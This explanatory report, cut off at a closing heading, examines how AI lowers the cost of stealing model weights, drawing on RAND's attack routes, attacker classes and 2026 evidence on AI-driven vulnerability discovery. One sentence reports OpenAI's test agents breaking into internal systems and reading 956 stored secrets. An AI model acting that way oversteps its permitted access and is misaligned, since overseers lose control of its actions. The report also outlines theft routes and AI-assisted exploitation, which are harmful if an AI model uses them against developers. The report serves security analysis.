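# How AI changes the different ways of stealing model weights

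## Weight theft, its routes and its attackers

Model weight theft is the unauthorised copying of an AI model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine its response to any input. A large language model is stored mostly as a very long file of these numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Attackers can get the file in dozens of ways, such as exploiting a software flaw, paying a bribe or tapping a cable. AI systems can now do part of an attacker's work, but how much that matters varies widely by method, because a bribe and a software exploit require very different resources.

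### What weights are and why a copy is worth stealing

At the start of training, the weights are close to random. A training program feeds the model text, compares its guess at the next word with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. After an enormous amount of text, the weights encode the model's abilities.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The report estimates that running a trained model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of one. At that rate, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief also needs the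 model's architecture, the structure of the calculation that uses the weights, but it may be possible to infer this from the weights themselves.

Attackers have reasons other than money to steal weights. A company that sells access to a model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that a clever prompt may make a model behave unsafely for a while, whereas a thief can turn stolen weights into a copy with no constraints at all. It also warns that a rival country could erase years of technological advantage by stealing weights.

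AI developers have other secrets, but most are either harder to guard or less exclusive. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many people at a company need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, and most people who work with the model never need to read the file. RAND concentrated on weights both because they are valuable and because they are the part of the system that a company has a reasonable chance of securing.

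### Getting in, reaching the weights, getting them out

Stealing such a file usually takes several steps. The attacker first has to get in, for example by obtaining an employee's password. That password probably opens an inbox and a calendar, not the servers that hold the weights, so the attacker has to work from there towards an account or a machine that can read them. The attacker then has to move several terabytes out of the company's systems without anyone noticing and stopping the transfer. Security specialists call this whole sequence a kill chain. A route, which RAND calls an attack vector, is one distinct way of advancing along it.

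Some thieves can skip steps. A researcher who already has permission to work with the weights doesn't need to break in, and the hard part may be copying them. A burglar who steals a storage device doesn't need to use the network. The size of the file helps the defender mainly at the last step, when the thief moves the weights out, because a large transfer is easier to spot or block than a small one.

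### RAND's inventory of 38 routes

RAND sorted the routes into nine categories. The examples here are everyday versions of one route from each.

| Category | Routes | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | An office computer has missed an update, and an intruder uses the flaw that the update would have closed |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | An employee types a password into a fake login page |
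| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | The software that checks logins has a bug that lets a stranger through |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Someone leaves a spare copy of a sensitive file on a poorly protected server |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | A competitor puts a great many questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | An eavesdropper taps the line between two offices |
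| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | A visitor leaves a rigged USB cable on a desk |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | A trusted supplier ships software that an intruder has altered |
| Human intelligence | 5 | An outsider pays an employee for help |

A single category can cover a wide range of attacks. Physical access runs from a USB cable that gives full remote control of a device, which RAND found on sale for $180, to armed break-in and military takeover. The AI-specific group includes distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and copies abilities without copying the weights. RAND counted distillation because the scope of its work included mimicry as well as theft, so not all of the 38 routes give the attacker the weights.

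To build the list, the researchers reviewed academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage, and interviewed 32 experts. They then looked for a real attack on a digital system in which each suggested route had worked. They kept a route if they found such an attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely to work, or if several experts vouched for real cases that had never become public. Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 routes. This is good evidence that the routes are real, though most of the victims were not AI companies and most of the attackers were not trying to steal a model.

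How far to trust the panel's judgements depends partly on who sat on it. Fourteen of the 32 members were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier developers, and two were experts on insider threats. The panel was strong on computer intrusion but had less expertise in spying, burglary and wiretapping, and its answers fit that pattern. The experts largely agreed about the four categories of ordinary digital attack, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and the interception of data. On the AI-specific routes, they agreed mainly that nobody could be sure.

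### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND also graded the attackers, because a route that is hopeless for a hobbyist can be routine for an intelligence service. Its five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, describe the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | What else the operation has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing in place beforehand |
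| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from a variety of professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
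| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State resources and access built up over decades |

These classes are thresholds on a continuum, and each by definition has all the capacities of those below it. The budget grows a millionfold from the lowest class to the highest, but the classes differ in more than money and staff. OC4 and OC5 operations also have legal cover and the ability to intercept communications infrastructure, and a criminal gang that unexpectedly came into $10 million would still have neither. The division between OC4 and the classes below it is probably the most important one for judging what AI can supply, because software can plausibly replace some of the hundred specialists but has no obvious way to replace a government's protection.

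OC3 includes criminal hacking groups, industrial spies and lone disgruntled employees. Such an employee has far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate but may have direct access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped them together because a company has to invest about as much to withstand the employee as the outside groups, even though the measures only partly overlap.

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the classes of attacker. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts, one at SL2 most professional opportunistic efforts, one at SL3 syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 most standard operations by leading states. The definition of SL5 is weaker, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. RAND recommended measures for each level. At SL1, a company uses commercial products sensibly, with multifactor authentication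 and access logs. By SL3, it keeps its weights on dedicated devices, and even authorised staff can reach them only through software designed to make copying hard. In 2024 RAND considered it infeasible to protect any model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and suggested that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy.

RAND said the levels were a starting point for discussion and not a standard, but developers have borrowed them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' published safety policies, quotes one that recommends security "generally aligned" with RAND's level 2 for a model able to greatly assist cyberattacks, and with level 4 for one that could automate AI research. The review calls "generally aligned" vague. That criticism has some merit, because the company adopted RAND's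 goals and principles but left out the concrete measures. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) still uses RAND's attacker classes as the reference for weight theft.

### What a feasibility score means

RAND scored how feasible each route is for each attacker class, from 1 to 5. The score reflects the chance that one operation by one attacker of that class succeeds against one target, in steps of 20 percentage points, from up to 20 percent for a 1 to more than 80 percent for a 5. Of the 38 routes, 28 score 1 for OC1. None scores 1 for OC5, and 20 score 5.

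RAND scored each route against an average technology company with SL1 protection, not a well-defended AI laboratory. For routes that consist of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumed that the company has that defence. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps must follow. Running code on a random company laptop with no useful permissions does not count. A score of 5 therefore does not mean an 80 percent chance of stealing a model.

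An attack succeeds in RAND's sense only if the weakness exists at the target, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to accept the cost and the risk. The last condition probably explains why military takeover gets a low score even for the strongest states, which have enough soldiers to attempt it. It also limits what one can conclude about AI from the scores, because a tool that makes an attack easier to carry out may leave the attacker just as reluctant to risk being caught.

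Each score also describes whichever member of the class is best at that route. In OC3 that may be a syndicate for one route and an employee for another, so no single OC3 attacker has all the abilities in the column.

Low scores may understate the risk. When RAND assigned protective measures to security levels, it treated a route as feasible for a class only if the score was above 1, so an "infeasible" route may still work one time in five. Repeated attempts raise the risk further. If ten independent operations each have a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. RAND estimated that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4-type operations a year, though not all against one company.

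The scores are also less precise than a five-point scale makes them look. Experts gave initial estimates, commented on RAND's tentative scores, and then debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of figures. RAND calls the results a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average, and it overruled experts who called a route infeasible for attackers already known to have used it. Experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state classes. The report is inconsistent about how many routes are open only to states, giving "about a dozen" in its summary and eight in the chapter on routes, while its table of scores shows nine.

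All the scores date from 2024 and describe what attackers could do then. RAND marked seven routes as liable to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific ones. It did not mark the discovery of new software flaws this way.

### The public record of thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI, found no confirmed and publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. No company or government appears to have confirmed one between then and early December 2026. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of the time had already leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral. Weights can leak without a break-in, and the report and RAND can both be right if a leak does not count as theft.

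Intruders and insiders have taken things other than weights from AI developers. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google engineer who, according to the Justice Department, had uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information containing AI trade secrets to a personal account. In April 2026 Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group had accessed Anthropic's Mythos model, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They could use the model, which is different from having a copy of its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September three US agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation of American models. Intruders can also be AI agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*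 (2026) reported that OpenAI's own test agents got into the company's internal systems in 2026 and read 956 stored secrets.

The lack of a confirmed weight theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and an owner who does notice may say nothing. In early 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how its technology was designed. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that the company told its staff and board but not the public, which learned of the breach from the press the following year. State attacks are even more likely to stay hidden. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

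## How to tell which routes AI makes cheaper

No theft of model weights has been confirmed, so nobody can count how often AI has helped with one. We can still infer where AI should help most, because the routes require different things and AI can supply only some of them.

### The limiting input

A route may require skilled work, money, special equipment, an accomplice, somebody's trust or physical access. To judge how much AI helps, we can list what the route requires and find the limiting input, which is the one the attacker is shortest of. The route gets much easier if AI can supply that input, but little changes if AI only adds to something the attacker already had plenty of.

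Finding an unknown flaw in a company's software mostly takes hours of expert work, which AI can do. Bribing an engineer requires finding one who will take the money. AI might help choose whom to approach and what to say, but the engineer can still refuse or report the offer to the security team.

How much AI helps depends on the attacker as well as the route. An amateur may not know how to turn a software flaw into a working attack, so they are limited by skill. An intelligence service with a hundred specialists is more likely to lack something else, such as a way into a building.

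*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) uses similar reasoning to decide what to test AI models for. It concentrates on the bottlenecks in typical attacks, because help at an easy step changes little. To find the bottlenecks, it uses records of real intrusions from the security firm Mandiant and experts' estimates of the relative cost of each phase in past cases. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, gives similar advice and adds that a bottleneck can occur at any stage of an attack. It also suggests that highly skilled, well-funded attackers may get less immediate value from AI than novices do, although they could do more harm with it.

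### What cheaper labour does to the cost

Suppose that labour makes up a share *s* of a route's cost, and that AI makes this labour *k* times cheaper. The rest of the cost, 1 − *s*, stays the same, while the labour part shrinks to *s*/*k*. The new cost, as a fraction of the old one, is

1 − *s* + *s*/*k*

If labour is 90 percent of a route's cost and AI makes labour ten times cheaper, the new cost is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the old one, so the route is about five times cheaper. If labour is only 20 percent of the cost, the same reduction in labour cost gives 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82, so the route is only 18 percent cheaper. These numbers are illustrative.

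Even if labour were free, the cost would fall by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), because the attacker would still have to pay for everything else. That limit is a factor of 10 in the first example and 1.25 in the second. Computer engineers know the same formula as Amdahl's law, which gives the maximum speedup of a program when only part of it runs faster.

The gains also shrink as AI improves. In the first example, once labour is ten times cheaper, it makes up only 47 percent of the cost. Another tenfold fall in the price of labour cuts the total from 0.19 to 0.109, so the second fall makes the route only 1.7 times cheaper. By then the limiting input may be equipment or money for bribes.

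Lower costs matter partly because they let an attacker make more attempts on the same budget. An attacker who can afford two independent attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success, has a 19 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If attempts become five times cheaper, the same budget covers ten, and the chance rises to 65 percent. Repeated attempts work better for probing software than for bribery, where one person who refuses can alert the company.

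One weakness of the formula is that the relevant cost is that of one more attack, which may be far below the cost of building the ability from nothing. Nevo and colleagues give the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has the staff and tools to find such flaws, and can use each one several times, pays much less per attack, so AI may save it less than that price suggests.

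The formula's second weakness is that it puts a price on every input, even those that can't be bought. A criminal gang can't buy a government's legal cover, for example. If a route depends on an input like that, the gang still can't use it, even if its cost falls a long way.

### Headroom

AI can make a route cheaper without making it much more likely to succeed. A route's headroom is how far an attacker's chance of success can still rise before it is nearly certain. That chance can grow by a factor of at most 1.25 on a route that already works four times in five, but by up to a factor of five on a route that works one time in five.

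Top state attackers already have the highest score on more than half of the routes in RAND's table. AI can add little to their success rate on those routes, though it could still let them attack more often or with fewer people.

However, those scores assume an average technology company with basic protection. Stronger defences leave AI more headroom to improve an attack. If they cut a route's chance of success from 80 percent to 20 percent, an AI that brought it back up to 60 percent would triple the attacker's chances. Headroom therefore differs between developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security.

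Hardening a target can also change which input limits the attacker. Getting through a badly configured network takes skill and patience. If the company then moves the weights to machines with no outside connection, the attacker may need somebody inside the building, and more skill may not help much. Hardening always leaves more room for AI to make the theft easier, but AI can't necessarily supply what the attacker now lacks.

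### The pattern in RAND's scores

Nine of the 38 routes score 1 for all three lower classes and higher for at least one of the two state classes. The last column below is an inference from what each route involves and is not part of RAND's scoring.

| Route | OC1 to OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Probable limiting input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a backdoor, a deliberate weakness, in the products or methods that control access | 1 | 2 | 2 | Influence over whoever makes them |
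| Side channels | 1 | 2 | 3 | A position near the machine, and rare expertise |
| Model extraction, or working out weights from a model's answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | Research skill, and enough answers |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 | Trained people on the spot |
| Breaking tamper-resistant hardware | 1 | 2 | 3 | The device itself, and a laboratory |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 | People willing to use force |
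| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 | An army, and a government willing to use it |
| Placing a candidate in a job at the company | 1 | 3 | 5 | A qualified person willing to spy |
| Putting pressure on the company as a whole | 1 | 3 | 5 | Power over the company |

Four of the nine routes are physical and two are human intelligence operations. None is ordinary software exploitation. Planting a backdoor comes closest, but the attacker creates a weakness instead of finding an existing one. Most of the nine seem to depend on physical presence, authority or a cooperative person, none of which AI can supply directly. Model extraction is the clearest exception, since it mainly takes queries and mathematics. For side channels and tamper-resistant hardware, AI could help interpret a signal or plan an attack on a chip, but someone still has to get to the machine.

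Finding and exploiting a single zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about or hasn't fixed, scores very differently, with 1 for OC1, 2 for OC2, 4 for OC3 and 5 for both state classes. An amateur has at most a one-in-five chance of success, while a criminal syndicate succeeds more often than not without any state powers. The two differ mostly in skill, staff, time and money. AI could plausibly raise a weak attacker's score on this route by several points.

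The pattern is only suggestive, because seven of the nine routes belong to categories on which RAND's experts disagreed widely. The scores also combine willingness with ability, so armed break-in may score 1 for criminals only because they fear prison.

RAND's own warnings about change are a poor guide to where AI helps attackers most. The seven routes it marked as liable to change very rapidly include finding flaws in machine-learning software, but not finding zero-days in general. Yet by February 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum, nearly every company's safety framework treated zero-day discovery as a major sign that a model had reached a dangerous level. RAND's marks covered change of any kind, so this was not exactly a failed forecast.

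### A quantitative model of AI misuse

RAND's scores don't assume that attackers have any particular AI system. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much AI adds. They built nine scenarios, each combining one of RAND's attacker classes with a type of target and a method, and measured the harm in dollars per year.

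| Attacker | Scenario | Estimated yearly damage with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing, then altering a company's invoices | Higher, with the largest rise of all |
| OC2 | Stealing data with purchased passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| OC3 | Flooding a company's website with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
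| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a mid-sized electricity utility | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large electricity utility | Higher |
| OC5 | Theft of design files from a weapons contractor | Lower |

The damage in each scenario is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the cost to the victim when it does. The researchers first estimated these factors for a world in which attackers get almost no benefit from AI. For ransomware (locking a victim's files and demanding payment) against small companies, they assumed 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group, a 6.4 percent chance of success and $0.8 million of damage per success. That comes to about $102 million a year.

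They then estimated how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI that could solve particular problems from Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. They did this once for the best models of October 2025 and once for a hypothetical model that could reliably complete every task in both tests.

The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step of the attack, so making a step certain helps more when that step was less likely to succeed. In the ransomware scenario, the attackers run their malicious code successfully 50 percent of the time, so making that step certain would double the overall chance, from 6.4 to 12.8 percent. They collect the victim's data 90 percent of the time, so making that step certain would raise the overall chance only to 7.1 percent.

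The researchers separate this kind of improvement, which they call efficacy uplift, from an increase in the number of attacks, which they call volume uplift. They define it as

volume uplift = (attempts per attacker with AI × attackers with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker without AI × attackers without AI)

For ransomware against small companies, the most likely values with the AI of October 2025 are about 12 groups making 215 attempts each, or 2,580 attempts instead of 2,000. That is a volume uplift of roughly 1.3. With the hypothetical stronger AI, the uplift is roughly 2.2. The paper's own uplift figures compare averages, so they won't match these exactly. Across the nine scenarios, volume uplift was largest for OC1 phishing and OC2 data theft.

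Estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, but AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The estimate fell in the last scenario, the closest to weight theft, in which a top state steals secret design files. This would fit the idea that a top state already has plenty of skilled labour, but the fall may be largely an artefact of the estimation method.

Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five kinds of security specialist. These simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder highly skilled operators. They also gave narrower ranges than the researchers had used for the world without AI, which alone could lower the average. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts predicted much larger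 increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so seven out of nine does not represent the share among all possible attacks. None of the nine scenarios involves burglary or bribery. They did not model how defenders would respond, and they advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. The figures for October 2025 are more than a year old, and those for the hypothetical stronger AI are probably a better guide to the present.

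The experts' reasons are more useful here than the totals, because they show two disagreements about which input is the limiting one. In a workshop between two rounds of estimates, some of the human experts argued that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. The LockBit gang, for example, asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that newcomers could manage alone with old ransomware code, but a gang without a reputation may have trouble getting victims to take it seriously. The experts also disagreed about the number of attempts. AI could save most of the time spent finding flaws and writing exploits, but a gang that attacks more often is more likely to attract attention.

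### If skilled attackers stop being scarce

Many companies' defences depend on expert attackers being rare. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, calls this assumption "attacker scarcity" in its essay *Offense at Scale*. A software company with 50 employees is unlikely to face an expert intrusion because the experts have more valuable targets, not because it is well defended. Large companies benefit too, since they can plan for a limited number of serious attempts.

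AI can undermine this assumption without carrying out a whole attack. If it speeds up the steps that used to require a specialist, one person can go after many more targets. Irregular describes a test in which a model has to find the flaw in an unusual digital signature scheme and use it to forge signatures. Until recently, such tasks were at the limit of what the best models could do. The essay gives no success rates, so it is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

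Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, make a similar argument in economic terms. They think a shortage of trained attackers, rather than of vulnerable companies, has kept the number of attacks low. They cite a UK government finding that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Most badly protected companies escape serious harm because attacking them isn't worth an expert's time. If AI lowers the cost of each additional attack, many more of these companies become worth attacking.

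Murphy and Stone also expect AI to make attackers harder to identify. Investigators rely partly on human habits, such as reusing old code or keeping regular working hours, which an AI agent may not have. If they are right, AI reduces the risk of arrest as well as the work involved, which could make some attackers willing to try things they would otherwise avoid. But Murphy and Stone accept that investigators will develop new methods in time.

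It is less clear how much would change for a leading AI developer if expert attackers were no longer scarce. Its weights are so valuable that a capable state would probably already assign its best people to steal them. The scarcity of experts may have protected the developer more from amateurs and small criminal groups than from states. It has probably also protected the developer's smaller suppliers and contractors, which few experts had a reason to attack.

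### Why AI doesn't simply move an attacker up a class

Each class on RAND's scale combines several things that an attacker can have separately, which is the main objection to saying that a good enough model turns an OC2 hacker into an OC4 attacker. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that attackers differ in funding, expertise, number of staff, existing access and infrastructure, and that they simplified these differences into a single scale. AI might give a lone hacker something like the hundred specialists of an OC4 operation, or at least those who work at a keyboard, but not the operation's budget or state powers.

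*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* avoids part of this problem by treating organisational capacity, operational infrastructure and financial capacity as separate attributes. This suits AI better because it can describe an attacker with the technical skill of a large team but the money and connections of one person. None of the five columns in RAND's table describes such an attacker, who might do nearly as well as OC4 on routes where skill is the limiting input. The OC2 score is probably still about right for routes that depend on territory or legal cover.

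The scales affect one another. A hacker who becomes more skilled can steal more money and spend it on bribes. Murphy and Stone point out that AI can already coach a beginner through setting up cloud servers. AI can therefore provide some money and infrastructure indirectly, but it is much harder to see how AI would get a criminal gang a government's permission to tap a cable.

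## Finding and exploiting software flaws

Breaking in through a software flaw mostly takes hours of expert work, which AI can do. The events of 2026 give some idea of how much AI helps.

### From a flaw to a way in

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that makes a program do something its makers didn't intend. Most flaws only annoy users, but some let a stranger read files or run code on somebody else's machine. To use an unknown flaw, an attacker has to find it, confirm that an outsider can trigger it, and build an exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw. The attacker then has to run the exploit before the target installs a patch that fixes the flaw.

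Suppose a document server checks users' permissions when they open a file, but not when they ask for a printable copy. Someone reading the code may notice the missing check. They still have to find out whether a stranger can reach the print function, because much suspicious-looking code turns out to be harmless. If a stranger can reach it, the exploit may be simple. Browsers and phones are much harder to exploit, because they have several layers of protection and the attacker may need to combine several flaws into an exploit chain.

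| Stage | What used to take expert time | What AI does now |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Reading code or probing a running program, often for weeks without a result | Much of the work, sometimes without the source code |
| Confirm | Separating real flaws from false alarms | Much of the work, though experts still improve the results |
| Build an exploit | Getting past the system's protections | Often succeeds, but some models are weaker here than at searching |
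| Use it in time | Studying a new patch and attacking before the target installs it | Speeds up the study of the patch |

RAND mentioned $500,000 as a possible price for a Chrome exploit, and most of that probably pays for this expert time. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that the difficulty of finding flaws has somewhat held back the spyware market. Only a handful of vendors could keep people who were able to find zero-days in Apple's iPhone software. NSO Group, one of the best-known vendors, reportedly kept several zero-days in reserve and switched between them as companies released patches.

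A flaw that already has a patch, known as an n-day, takes less work to exploit because someone else has already found it. The attacker can also compare the old and new versions of the program to see what the patch changed. An n-day works only against organisations that haven't installed the patch, so the attacker needs to act quickly or choose a target that is slow to install it.

AI has quickly become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, grades its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in 2023 could do tasks that require less than a year of experience. In 2025, they began to complete tasks that typically require ten years or more.

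### Where attackers stood in 2024

Nevo and colleagues scored five routes that depend directly on flaws in ordinary or machine-learning software.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws that the target hasn't patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reported flaws without a complete patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Single zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
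| Flaws in the machine-learning software stack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Even an amateur had a roughly even chance of exploiting known flaws, so AI had limited room to improve those odds. It had much more room to help attackers exploit zero-days at scale. With a steady supply of zero-days, an attacker can switch to another when the maker releases a patch, which may otherwise end the attacker's access that day. In 2024 a criminal syndicate had at most a 40 percent chance of maintaining such a supply, and a lone professional at most 20 percent. Both probably lacked expert time more than anything else.

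The machine-learning stack is the software that trains and runs models. Its scores are almost the same as those for single zero-days, which makes sense because the work is similar. The stack matters more to an AI developer than to most companies because some of it handles the weights directly.

### Tests of AI on real flaws

XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, has compared successive models on flaws that people had already discovered in open-source applications. Its researchers had AI agents try to find and exploit those flaws in the vulnerable versions of the applications. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 40 percent of the flaws, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed 10 percent.

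On XBOW's benchmark, GPT-5.5 did better without the applications' source code than GPT-5 did with it. This matters for weight theft because an outsider usually can't read a company's private code. The benchmark is weaker evidence, however, because XBOW sells products that use these models, and because the flaws were already public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* reports XBOW's finding that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was exceptional at reasoning about source code but less effective at exploitation. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security companies consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings. *GPT-5.5 and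 XBOW* (Ford, 2026) adds that a model needs surrounding software to keep track of a long investigation and combine exploits. XBOW sells such software, but an attacker can build or borrow something similar.

Agents can also find far more flaws when they share information. CyberScoop describes an experiment in which Anthropic set AI agents to search 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, and a team that shared information found 266 using 27 million. The team therefore found almost 13 times as many flaws with about four times as many tokens. Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85 per 100 million tokens, and at that rate the team's run would cost about $23. A small criminal group could pay for it even with a model a hundred times as expensive, so the token counts don't support CyberScoop's suggestion that few people could afford such research.

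Developers can restrict access to their best models, but rivals catch up. Anthropic initially gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic expected other companies to need six to 18 months to match the model's hacking ability, but GPT-5.5 came close by early May.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5, counting only tasks that both models in each pair always solved.

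CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. A developer has no more control over a model whose weights are published than over a stolen one, so restricting a leading model gives defenders some months to prepare but doesn't protect them permanently.

### How attackers use it

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims at once. Google told the software's maker about the flaw, which may have prevented the attack.

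The exploit got around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. An attacker still needed a valid username and password. The developer had made a logic mistake by building in an exception that trusted something it shouldn't have. Older automated tools tend to miss such mistakes because they mostly look for crashes and mishandled input. A language model can compare what the code does with what its developer apparently meant it to do.

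Google was highly confident that AI helped both find the flaw and build the exploit. Its published evidence is mainly the style of the code, which included tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that AI wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw.

State groups also use AI, often to work at a larger scale. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploit code. Google thinks the group could not practically have managed such a large collection of exploits without AI.

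So far, faster use of known flaws seems to matter more than new zero-days. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported on a later study in which Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. Google attributed the increase to the rapid use of high-risk flaws, not to a surge in zero-days. It also found that attackers were getting better at using AI to study patches, which it said they may find easier or more efficient than discovering new flaws. Google did not establish how much of the increase AI caused.

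### What the rising counts show

Most publicly known flaws get an entry in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the new entries.

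Some of the growth is administrative, because more organisations are now allowed to issue CVE numbers, as Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, points out. The catalogue also depends on people reporting what they find, and an attacker with a new zero-day has good reason to keep it secret. The count is therefore better evidence that searching for flaws has become easier than that attackers hold more zero-days.

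According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, about 1.4 percent. The number of CVE entries has doubled, however, and if that share applied to every entry, it would mean about 670 exploited flaws in 2025 and about 1,400 by mid-November 2026. Zero Day Clock advises against dividing exploited flaws by CVE entries at all, because changes in who may file an entry affect only the number of entries.

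Attackers don't seem unusually likely to exploit flaws discovered by AI. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported in July that attackers had used about 1 percent of them. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was helping vulnerability research more than exploitation for now. Many of these flaws may be in obscure software or be of little use to an attacker, and finding thousands of them doesn't help someone who wants one particular company's weights.

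### The race to install patches

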